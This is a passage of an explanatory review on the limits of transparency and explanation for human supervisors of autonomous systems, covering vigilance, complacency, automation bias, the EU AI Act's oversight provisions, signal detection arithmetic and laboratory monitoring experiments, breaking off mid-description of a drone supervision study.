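# Limits of transparency and explanation for safe human supervision of autonomous systems

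## What supervisors of autonomous systems do and what transparency is meant to give them

In human supervision of an autonomous system, a machine carries out a task while a person watches it and steps in when it fails. Driving is the most familiar case. A driver on a motorway switches on a feature that steers the car and controls its speed, and for hours nothing goes wrong. Then a truck crosses the road ahead, the car does not slow down, and the driver has a few seconds to notice and brake. Something close to this happened in 2016, when a Tesla running on Autopilot software failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), cites the fatal crash that followed as a case of a system operating beyond what it could interpret.

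Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the office of the US Air Force's then chief scientist, Mica Endsley, defines it as an arrangement in which the system takes in information, decides and acts, while a person can set goals and intervene as needed. Pilots with a flight computer, power grid operators and people who set an AI agent to work on their computer all do some version of this job. They are all supervisors, whether a study calls them operators, drivers or overseers.

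The standard vocabulary for automated cars comes from the engineering society SAE International, which launched its six levels of driving automation in 2014, according to *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the public-education campaign PAVE. In SAE's chart (2022), Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help such as automatic emergency braking. A Level 1 feature steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 feature does both. At these levels, the person must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate as needed. At Levels 3 and 4, the car drives itself under limited conditions. The person must take over when a Level 3 feature requests it, but Level 4 and 5 features do not require this. A Level 5 feature can drive under all conditions.

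The motorway driver has Level 2, or partial driving automation. SAE counts this person as driving even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, but that classification doesn't ensure that they pay attention as a driver would. At Level 3, the car takes on part of the supervision and must detect its own limits early enough to request help. The EDPS's list of flawed assumptions about oversight includes the belief that systems will reliably do this, since a system may register high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for handing over control.

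### How supervisors lose track

To step in well, a supervisor needs situation awareness. *Human-AI Teaming* (US National Academies, 2022) uses Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. For example, the driver of an automated car perceives a truck and a steady speedometer, comprehends that the car has not detected the truck, and projects a collision. A driver can easily reach only the first level by seeing the truck and assuming that the car has detected it too.

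People are also bad judges of their own awareness. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites her meta-analysis of 37 studies, which found a very poor correlation between people's ratings of their own situation awareness and objective measures of it. A supervisor who no longer understands the situation may therefore not realize it.

Writers often confuse the terms for how supervisors lose awareness. Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare events during a long watch, and the vigilance decrement is its decline as the watch goes on. According to the US Air Force report, this decline can begin after as little as 30 minutes. Complacency is checking the system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Checking a very reliable system only occasionally can be sensible, so calling a supervisor complacent requires some view of how much checking would have been right.

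Over-reliance means accepting a system's output or action when it is wrong. Automation bias means using an automated cue in place of one's own search for information, and so repeating the system's errors and omissions. A driver who reads messages for a minute at a time is complacent. A driver who looks up, sees a truck ahead and trusts the car to brake is over-relying on it. A driver who takes the absence of a dashboard warning as proof that the road is clear shows automation bias. People can make these errors even when they are alert and attending to the task. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

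A supervisor who has lost track of the task is out of the loop, and is slow to detect that something has gone wrong and then slow to diagnose it and intervene. The US Air Force report gives three causes: interfaces provide too little information and feedback; supervisors must monitor for long periods, which people do badly; and they shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it. A better display could fully fix only the first. Most disputes about transparency center on how much a display can do about the other two.

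### Transparency, explanation and alarms

For a supervisor, transparency means a running display of the system's state, plans, reasons and uncertainty. Writing about AI also uses the word in other ways, such as for companies' openness about their data and methods. According to Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, such a display should let people tell what information the system has and lacks about the situation, what it is doing and why, what it will do next, and whether it can handle the conditions coming up. She later added the source and reliability of the information and the system's confidence in its own assessments. In a car, the screen might draw the lane and the vehicles the software has detected, mark a planned lane change, and show when the lane markings are becoming hard to read. In the case of the undetected truck, the screen would show an empty road even though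 the truck was visible through the windscreen.

An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output or action. The National Academies committee calls explanations backward-looking and expects that in fast-moving settings they will mainly improve the supervisor's mental model, their understanding of how the system behaves. A driver who learns that their car braked because it mistook a shadow for an obstacle can better anticipate the next false braking, but the explanation arrives after the first has already happened. When there is time to read an explanation, as when an official reviews a benefits decision, the committee thinks it can directly inform the decision.

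An alarm, such as a chime or a vibrating seat, prompts the supervisor to look immediately but does not explain what the system is doing. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021) excludes systems that only inform, alert or warn, because they automate none of the driving and do not change the driver's role. Unlike a silent display, an alarm can reach a supervisor who is looking elsewhere. But software that has not detected a truck cannot warn about it, and for the same reason its display may show high confidence just when the supervisor needs a warning.

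### Five steps to stopping a failure

To stop a failure, a supervisor has to get through five steps.

1. Look: attend to the system or its surroundings while there is still something to see.
2. Notice: pick out the sign that matters, such as a truck ahead and no drop in speed.
3. Recognise it as a failure: understand that the system is not dealing with the situation.
4. Decide to act: choose to intervene, and choose how.
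5. Act in time: carry out the intervention before the harm occurs.

Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, reviewed twelve articles and concluded that a supervisor who must take over has to regain situation awareness, assess the risk, choose a course of action and intervene, often in the middle of another task. They cite an estimate that people need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking control of an automated vehicle. A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 825 metres in that time. Supervisors need the ability to act as well as understanding, and Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, make sufficient causal power over the system and its effects a condition of effective oversight.

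The steps form a chain, so their probabilities multiply. Taking each probability on the condition that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(stop) = P(look) × P(notice) × P(recognise) × P(decide) × P(act in time)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver is looking on 60 per cent of the occasions when the car fails, and completes each of the four later steps 90 per cent of the time. The driver then stops about 39 per cent of failures. A display that made noticing and recognising certain would raise this to about 49 per cent, and no improvement to the later steps could raise it above 60. If the same display reassured the driver so much that they were looking on only 49 per cent of those occasions, the gain would disappear.

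Designers use transparency mainly to help supervisors notice problems, recognise what they are and decide what to do. Displaying what the system has detected lets the supervisor compare it with the world. Showing the system's goals and confidence helps them tell a failure from an odd but sound manoeuvre, and showing its plans helps them decide whether to intervene. A forecast of the system's next action can also give them more time to intervene. All of this depends on the supervisor looking, which an ordinary display does little to prompt.

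### Why transparency became a standard answer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The fourth paragraph of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lists what the provider must enable a supervisor to do, as appropriate and proportionate. The supervisor must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The supervisor must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. *Recital 73*, in the Act's preamble, adds that there should be mechanisms to guide and inform supervisors about whether, when and how to intervene,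 and that supervisors should have the competence, training and authority for the role.

Of the five steps, these provisions cover recognising, deciding and acting well, but looking less well. Providers have to make monitoring possible, but not to keep a person monitoring for hours. The clause on automation bias comes closest to addressing this, but as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe the duty, it requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, and a person who is aware of it may still over-rely on the system. For remote biometric identification, the Act goes beyond awareness and requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, except where the law treats this as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

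Article 14 does not yet apply. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason. Even then, Article 14 will not bind carmakers directly, because the Act leaves motor vehicles to their own approval rules.

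Human-factors researchers had been making the case for transparency long before the Act. In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) starts from what she calls the automation conundrum, in which the more autonomous, reliable and robust a system becomes, the lower its supervisors' situation awareness and the less likely they are to be able to take over. Engineers therefore cannot count on solving this problem by improving the system, unless they improve it so much that it no longer needs a supervisor. Endsley also cites a study of major airlines from 1972 to 2013, which counted 26 accidents in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. Another review she cites ranks inadequate understanding of automation and its poor transparency among the biggest factors in such accidents and incidents.

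Machine learning strengthens Endsley's argument for transparency. Pilots can study the rules of a conventional autopilot in training, although even trained pilots misread its modes. A learned system has no such rules to study, and updates may change its behaviour every month or week. Training therefore becomes outdated, and the supervisor has to judge from the display what the system can currently do. Endsley prefers a live display to explanations because people making decisions in real time cannot stop to work through the reasons for each action. She also cites reviews of operator experiments reporting that transparency improves situation awareness and helps people get back into the loop.

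The National Academies committee records a contrary view, which it attributes to Miller (2021). On this view, people in demanding, time-pressed settings have no attention to spare for evaluating an AI system, so transparency has to come beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in reviews, instead of on the screen. The committee left the matter open for research. The EDPS lists "Transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight" as a questionable assumption, though in the same paper it asks for confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision.

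Endsley writes that even with effective transparency, people who rely on the system and direct their attention elsewhere may miss problems that need them, particularly in continuous tasks such as driving and flying. To address this, she suggests other measures, including dividing the work so that people have something meaningful to do, and designing systems that can detect when they cannot handle a situation and ask for help.

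## Theories of attention and what they predict about transparency

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the difficulty of supervising automation decades before anyone supervised an AI agent. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) dealt mainly with process plants, where computers handled much of the routine control. Designers who thought operators unreliable automated whatever they could, which left operators to watch the machine and take over when it failed.

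Taking over from an automated system is hard partly because skills fade without use. An operator who has only monitored a plant for months is out of practice when it malfunctions, which is when the job takes more skill than usual. The operator also needs a sense of what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get this feel for the process. An operator who must take over immediately has to act on very little information.

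Citing Norman Mackworth's experiments, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, even an operator who never tired couldn't check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

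She also considered an early form of transparency, a screen showing the values the process should have at each moment. She objected that operators will not watch the screen if failure is very unlikely, and that a computer that can work out the right values can also compare them with the actual ones and sound an alarm. Her doubt about very good displays was more tentative. People remember best what they have had to think about, so a display that needs no thought may support fast reactions but teach the operator little about the plant.

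Bainbridge still called people impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to her paper, goes further and treats the variability of human performance as an asset that most of the field's usual remedies depend on.

### Why attention fades

Mackworth studied radar operators during the Second World War and found that their detection accuracy declined over long watches, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts. Psychologists still disagree about the cause, and their explanations predict different effects of a richer display.

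Overload theories hold that continuous watching uses up limited mental resources faster than they recover, which causes lapses in attention. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites experiments in which more demanding tasks produced a larger decline in performance over time. According to *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, accuracy also falls further over time when people have to hold spatial information in mind. These theories predict that a display's effect depends on whether it adds or removes mental work. Confidence scores that a driver must remember and compare with the road would speed up the decline. Outlines drawn on the windscreen around every detected vehicle might slow it, because an undetected truck would stand out.

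According to underload theories, watching demands so little that people get bored, begin to respond automatically, and let their thoughts drift. Early versions attributed this to falling arousal, but *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that low arousal doesn't explain why people find watching effortful, tiring and stressful. Later versions, based on mind-wandering, explain this better. If they are right, a display helps when it gives the supervisor something to do, such as making a choice that depends on changing information, while a panel that reports no problems for three hours adds to the monotony.

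Resource-control theory combines parts of both accounts. In this theory, the total amount of attention stays the same, but people gradually lose the control that keeps it on the task, so more of it goes to mind-wandering. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tested the theory and found that vigilance and executive control declined together. This fits the theory but does not prove that one decline causes the other. For designers, the theory suggests that extra information will help little unless something also keeps bringing the supervisor's attention back to the task.

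These theories mostly describe people with one thing to watch, but supervisors usually have other work too. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and concluded that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The supervisor shifts attention from the task that the machine usually does well to tasks that nobody else will do. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this can turn into what Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness".

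This account is less encouraging for display designers. A display could regain the attention of a supervisor who has turned to other work only by making checks quicker or more likely to find something. Otherwise, someone would have to remove the competing tasks. Experimenters have measured how many failures people miss under such conditions, and simple arithmetic shows why a sensible person might stop checking.

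### When a check is worth the time

Suppose a person supervises an AI agent that processes invoices and must decide whether to check each one. A check pays when:

failure rate × chance of catching the failure × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose the agent fails on 1 invoice in 1,000, a check catches half of the failures, and each uncaught failure takes the supervisor an hour to repair. Each check then saves an average of 1/1,000 × 0.5 × 3,600 = 1.8 seconds. If it takes 5 seconds, a supervisor who wants to save time will rightly skip it.

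Now suppose that an explanation raises the chance of catching a failure to 0.9. The check is then worth 3.2 seconds, which still doesn't justify spending 5. It is worthwhile only if the explanation also shortens the check to 3 seconds, perhaps by pointing to the line of the invoice that the agent relied on. If the developer then improves the agent so that it fails on 1 invoice in 10,000, the same check is worth about a third of a second and is no longer worthwhile.

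This calculation assumes that the supervisor knows the failure rate, that all invoices look equally risky, that a caught failure causes no loss and that checks never raise false alarms. Real supervisors don't know these figures, but they will reach a similar estimate after a few hundred checks that find nothing. The assumption of equal risk matters most. If the system could mark an invoice as having a 1 in 50 chance of failure, checking it would be worth 36 seconds even without an explanation. A confidence score that directs the supervisor to doubtful cases could therefore help more than an explanation of every case, provided the system's confidence is low when it is wrong.

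The loss also often falls on someone else. If a supplier loses another nine hours to each failure, a check saves 18 seconds overall on average, but still only 1.8 for the supervisor. Skipping a 5-second check is now complacent, because the stakes warrant it even though it takes the supervisor more time than it saves them. An explanation doesn't change who bears these losses, but an employer can, by penalizing supervisors for missed failures or paying them for the time that checks take.

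The formula suits office work better than driving. A driver may lose forty years of life. Even if the chance of a failure at a given moment is 1 in 10 million, a glance with a 0.5 chance of preventing that loss saves about a minute of life on average. Drivers who look away for long periods therefore lose more time on average than they gain. Either they misjudge the risk, or their attention has drifted without a decision, as the vigilance theories describe.

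### What an explanation adds for someone who looks

A supervisor who looks at the system still has to tell failure from normal operation. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people detect signals in noise, separates the ability to tell the two apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. Each look gives the supervisor an impression of how wrong things are. These impressions follow one bell curve when the system is working and another, with a higher mean, when it is failing. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is the supervisor's sensitivity, written d′. The supervisor intervenes when the impression exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

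The best place for the criterion depends on how rare failures are and what mistakes cost. Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 is a failure and that a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the supervisor should intervene only when the impression is at least β times as likely under failure as under normal operation, where

β = (0.999 / 0.001) × (1 / 100) ≈ 10

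If the curve for normal operation is centred on 0 and the curve for failure on d′, the optimal criterion is d′/2 + ln(β)/d′. With a d′ of 2, that is 2.15, slightly above the centre of the failure curve. A supervisor who applies this criterion perfectly therefore detects only 44 per cent of failures, because failures are so rare that weak evidence of one is usually a false alarm. If an explanation raises d′ to 3, the criterion moves to 2.27 and detection rises to 77 per cent. The supervisor also makes fewer wrong interventions, about 15 for each failure detected instead of 36.

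Few supervisors look every time, so the share of failures detected depends on both sensitivity and looking:

| How often the supervisor looks | Without the explanation (d′ = 2) | With the explanation (d′ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Four times in five | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| One time in five | 0.09 | 0.15 |

For someone who looks one time in five, the explanation raises detection from 0.09 to 0.15. Getting the same person to look four times in five without the explanation would raise it to 0.35.

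The figures assume bell curves of equal width, no penalty for correct decisions, and a supervisor who knows how common failures are and is no more likely to look during a failure than at any other time. They also assume that the explanation doesn't change how often the supervisor looks. The most generous assumption is that the explanation helps people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. If it only makes the system's output more convincing, d′ stays at 2 and the supervisor demands stronger evidence before stepping in. Raising the criterion by half a standard deviation would cut detection from 44 to 26 per cent, even for someone who looks every time.

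### Whether the information belongs on the screen

Miller's case for moving transparency from the screen to training and reviews starts from workload. Organisations often automate a task because people are too busy, and reading about what the machine is doing uses up some of the attention the machine was supposed to free. Planning can supply some of the same information in advance. A supervisor who helped plan a drone's search knows roughly where the drone should be and what it will do next, and mainly needs to hear about departures from the plan.

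Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath that supports the point about workload. Ephrath reported that a system performed worse when a computer helped its operators, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Training also improves the result in the invoice calculation, since it can raise the chance of catching a failure without lengthening the check.

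Many failures are departures from the plan, and only current information can reveal them. A driver who learned last month that the car handles motorways well cannot use that knowledge to tell that it has missed the truck ahead. Bainbridge found a similar limit in simulator training, which cannot reproduce unknown faults and so has to teach general strategies.

Miller's argument also depends on the supervisor being busy. It applies much better to a person directing several drones in an emergency than to a driver who has had nothing to do for two hours. The driver has attention to spare, and if the underload theories are right, having something relevant to think about might help, as long as it doesn't draw their eyes from the road. For busy supervisors, a reasonable compromise is to explain the system's general behaviour in advance and use the screen only to show what has changed.

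### The automation conundrum and the control problem

Endsley's automation conundrum is that a more reliable system leaves its supervisor less aware and less able to take over. This can happen even if people are not lazy or bored. In the invoice calculation, improving the agent made checking it a waste of time. Signal detection theory predicts the conundrum even for a supervisor who never looks away. If failures fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, β rises to about 100, and the ideal supervisor with a d′ of 2 detects 10 per cent of failures instead of 44 per cent.

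The same figures show that safety can improve despite the conundrum. In a million cases, failures fall from 1,000 to 100, and the number the supervisor misses falls from about 560 to about 90. Although the supervisor catches a much smaller share of the failures, the system and supervisor together are safer. That gain can disappear if people respond by using the system more. With ten times as many cases, about 900 failures would get through. Transparency can help here too, since raising d′ to 3 increases detection of the rarer failures from 10 to 49 per cent, again assuming that the supervisor always looks.

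Some human-factors researchers think transparency largely resolves the conundrum. A NASA slide presentation describes how a higher degree of automation causes greater problems when it fails, attributes those problems to lost situation awareness, and proposes transparency as the remedy. It presents transparency as a possible "free lunch" because designers could reduce the problems caused by failures without giving up some of the benefits of automation, as they would by automating less. Slides hosted by the National Academies cite a 2022 review by Wickens, Helton and colleagues, in which 12 of 15 studies found that transparency reduced the problems caused by automation failure and sometimes eliminated them.

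That is strong evidence that displays have some use, but weaker evidence against Bainbridge, whose operator stops watching the screen because failures almost never happen. That condition is hard to recreate in an experiment of ordinary length. Saghafian and colleagues call transparency crucial to overcoming the conundrum, but conclude that oversight also requires the authority and ability to take control. Endsley's model in *From Here to Autonomy* also goes beyond displays, combining interface design with decisions about how much to automate, when to shift work between person and machine, and how finely the person controls it.

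Some philosophers argue that in high-stakes work, nobody should be reduced to monitoring a system that is reliable but imperfect. People who supervise such systems tend to become complacent, over-reliant or too diffident, which they call the control problem. The danger lies between unreliable systems, which keep people alert, and nearly perfect ones, which hardly need supervision. In their view, a system should either be clearly better than a human expert or leave the person a real share of the task.

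On this view, transparency does not remove the main cause of complacency, which is the system's good record. But reliability varies by situation. A car may drive almost perfectly on a dry motorway and poorly in low sun, and a display that showed the difference could give the driver a reason to be suspicious at the right time. The proposed standard is also hard to apply. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 representative cases without a failure, and a software update may make the result obsolete. Even a system that beats experts on average may fail where an attentive person would not, as with the white truck.

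### How much of oversight transparency can supply

Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a supervisor needs causal power over the system, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to be effective. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation and the available actions. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk.

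Their paper sorts 16 factors by the conditions they help or hinder. Making a system understandable, for example through explanations or logs, contributes only to epistemic access. Motivation and good job design each contribute to three conditions, and training can contribute to all four. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles so dull to oversee that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. That supervisor lacks self-control in their sense, however good the display is. They add that epistemic access often requires self-control first but does not produce it.

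Still, transparency could decide the outcome when a supervisor is alert, well motivated and has a working stop button, because access to information may then be the only one of the four conditions left unmet. Sterz and colleagues also acknowledge that some factors affect different conditions in different settings, and that some of their classification needs considerable empirical research.

The conditions may also be less separate than the classification suggests. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These self-reports do not establish that the participants knew less, but they give designers a reason to provide real options along with information. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on job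 design research to suggest that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely. A display might contribute to this if it let supervisors take part in the task as well as watch it. In 1983, Bainbridge suggested a modest step of this kind, enriching operators' work by letting them design their own displays.

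## Laboratory experiments on distraction, fatigue and over-reliance in monitoring

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on watching from Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, which he ran to find out how long airborne radar operators should work. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the apparatus as a pointer that moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one each second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which came 12 times in 20 minutes. Some people watched continuously for one or two hours, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. After the first half-hour, people missed many more skips, and this continued for the rest of the session. Those who took the break recovered fully.

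The clock was about as transparent as a machine can be, with one moving part, and the participants knew exactly what a fault looked like. In one of Mackworth's conditions, a second display showed an aircraft that would enter a danger zone after an hour, and participants were told to expect more signals then. Their performance did not improve. But a telephone call after an hour, encouraging people to try harder, produced a sharp recovery. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, class the call as an interruption. They write that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, whereas interruptions and feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline.

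Klein and Feltmate also reproduce results from three laboratories whose tasks had about 30 signals an hour. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85 to 75 per cent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 per cent to slightly above 50, over 80 minutes in one and 120 minutes in the other.

### Why detection falls

Signal detection theory allows two explanations for such a fall. People may become less sensitive, so that a skip looks more like a normal step, or they may adopt a stricter criterion and stop reporting skips they are unsure of. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded from their experiments that the criterion changed, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor concluded from theirs that sensitivity fell. Later reviewers also disagreed. In 1977, John Swets found that the criterion consistently became stricter, while sensitivity fell only sometimes, by about 20 per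 cent. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them.

The argument has lasted so long partly because people in these experiments raise very few false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a loss of sensitivity lowers detections and raises false alarms, while a stricter criterion lowers both. If false alarms start near zero, they can hardly fall further, so the two explanations predict almost the same data.

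A hypothetical example shows how hard it can be to tell a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity. If a person starts with a sensitivity of 3 and a criterion 2.5 standard deviations above the average impression of a normal event, they detect 69 per cent of signals and raise about 1.2 false alarms in 200 normal events. If the criterion rises to 3, detection falls to 50 per cent and false alarms fall to about 0.3. If sensitivity falls to 2.5 instead, detection also falls to 50 per cent, but false alarms stay at 1.2. An experimenter would have to distinguish the two cases by whether the person raised one false alarm or none.

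Thomson and colleagues (2016) tried to get around the problem by provoking more false alarms. Participants watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged creatures, and for one group the stream also included lures, which were the names of creatures without four legs. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and lures, participants' criterion for responding had become stricter but their sensitivity had not fallen. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019) repeated the experiment and replicated the result with corrected measures of signal detection, but not with traditional ones.

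McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signals and found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, in which people fail to respond at all. When other researchers applied the same method to a larger data set, they found evidence of lapses but not of lower sensitivity.

The answer matters for display design because better information could offset lower sensitivity or relax an overly strict criterion, but it cannot help a supervisor whose attention has lapsed. Klein and Feltmate expect no single explanation to cover every task, which seems right given how much the results depend on the task and the statistics.

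### When targets are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been monitoring for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 image in 100 did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people had learned that nearly all the images contained no tool.

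An older experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) fits this explanation. Every two seconds, participants saw a row of six discs and had to report when one was slightly larger than the others. The researchers varied the share of rows with a larger disc from 2 to 36 per cent. When these targets were more common, participants detected more of them but also raised more false alarms, as would be expected if they had become readier to respond. Over time, detections and false alarms both tended to fall, while sensitivity stayed the same.

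Learning may therefore account for part of what looks like fatigue. Participants start out expecting more targets than they will get, partly because they have just practised finding them, and then lower their expectations. Craig (1978) reanalysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this. The ideal supervisor described in the previous section adjusts for the same reason when failures become rarer.

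Displays that show when the risk of failure has changed help only if people adjust in this way. But the people Mackworth warned about a danger zone had that kind of information and did no better. A warning may need to prove accurate a few times before people act on it.

### Over-reliance and competing tasks

In Mackworth's test, people did all the detecting themselves. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had a machine do the detecting and asked people to catch its mistakes. Forty participants completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, steering by hand and managing the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every 10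 minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. The constant condition included both good and poor automation, so a good record can't fully explain the difference. Steady performance, even if mediocre, seems to give people a settled idea of what the machine will do. When its reliability keeps changing, they have a reason to keep checking.

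The effect disappeared when watching the systems was the participants' only task. They then detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how the reliability varied. This finding was a main part of the evidence that led Parasuraman and Manzey to attribute complacency to competing demands on attention. A driver whose only task is to watch the system may start another, such as reading messages, and so create the competition that the experimenters had to build in. But the experiment gives no reason to expect complacency in a driver who doesn't, and the decline that Mackworth measured would have to explain any failures that driver missed.

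Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied how well people take over after automation fails. Their participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or make a choice. The researchers varied how much of the decision the system took over, and then made it fail. Participants who had let the system decide took longer to make decisions for themselves afterwards and understood the situation less well. These effects were smaller when participants had kept some control.

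Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift to receiving information passively, which the US Air Force report also lists. If they are right, a supervisor who has to choose between two routes will probably know more about both than one who reads a good explanation of why the software chose the first.

### Four hours with little to do

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) came closer to the conditions of a real shift. Participants spent four hours supervising simulated unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The software planned the vehicles' work and prompted participants for input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

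Hart's (2010) master's thesis on the experiment, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, reports usable data from 30 people aged 19 to 32. They sat in groups of three, each supervising four vehicles, and could use their phones, read, eat, talk or browse the internet on a second screen.

The required tasks took up less than 2 per cent of the session. Participants made extra work for themselves by ordering more searches or revising plans, and spent 11 per cent of the time working with the software. This share was about the same regardless of how often the software prompted them. Video recordings showed that they gave the screen their full attention for 34 per cent of the time, watched it while doing something else for 22 per cent, and were distracted for 44 per cent. Full attention declined from the first hour to the third and then levelled off.

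Hart ranked the participants by how many targets they found and destroyed, and how quickly. The eight best divided their time very differently:

| Rank | Full attention | Divided attention | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 4 | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| 5 | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| 6 | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| 7 | 17% | 15% | 69% |
| 8 | 41% | 23% | 36% |
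| All 30 participants | 34% | 22% | 44% |

The winner, a 19-year-old student, hardly spoke and watched the screen for most of the four hours. The runner-up argued about politics with another participant for about two hours, but he turned back to the simulation roughly 42 times an hour. That participant looked away from the conversation just as often, but toward a project on her laptop, and did not finish among the best. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction in such work by switching their attention efficiently.

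That conclusion depends heavily on the pace of the task. The runner-up looked at his screen about every 86 seconds, and his vehicles needed almost an hour to cross the map, so he lost little by looking away. In the same 86 seconds, a car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 2.6 kilometres. The scores also measured how well people found and destroyed targets, not how quickly they caught a sudden software failure. Although some very distracted participants did well, those who paid more attention tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.37, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

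The same laboratory then tried to teach the runner-up's habit to others. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested nine students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in two four-hour sessions. In one session, chimes prompted the students to look at the screen. The chimes made no significant difference to their scores, and some students found them confusing because they sounded when the student was already working with the software.

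These students were distracted for only 12 per cent of the time, so the chimes had little to correct. The first group was distracted for 44 per cent of the time, although both were small groups of mostly young people doing nearly the same boring job in the same laboratory. A questionnaire suggested that the second group was unusually resistant to boredom, which may partly explain the difference. Its members also paid less attention in their second session than in their first, and several explained that they now knew how little watching the system needed.

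### Overload, underload and lack of sleep

Researchers use "fatigue" for several conditions that need different remedies. One is the exhaustion that comes from sustained hard work. Another is what Desmond and Hancock (2001) call passive fatigue, in which people with too little to do get bored and disengage from the task. A third is sleepiness, which comes from too little sleep or working at night and can affect someone whose work is neither too hard nor too dull.

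Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, tried to induce passive fatigue. For two hours, 131 psychology students supervised four simulated drones, with about two small tasks arriving each minute. In the harder of the two main tasks, the software marked tanks it had identified as hostile, and the student had 20 seconds to check them and approve or reject the recommendation. The software was right 60 per cent of the time for one group and 86.7 per cent for the other.

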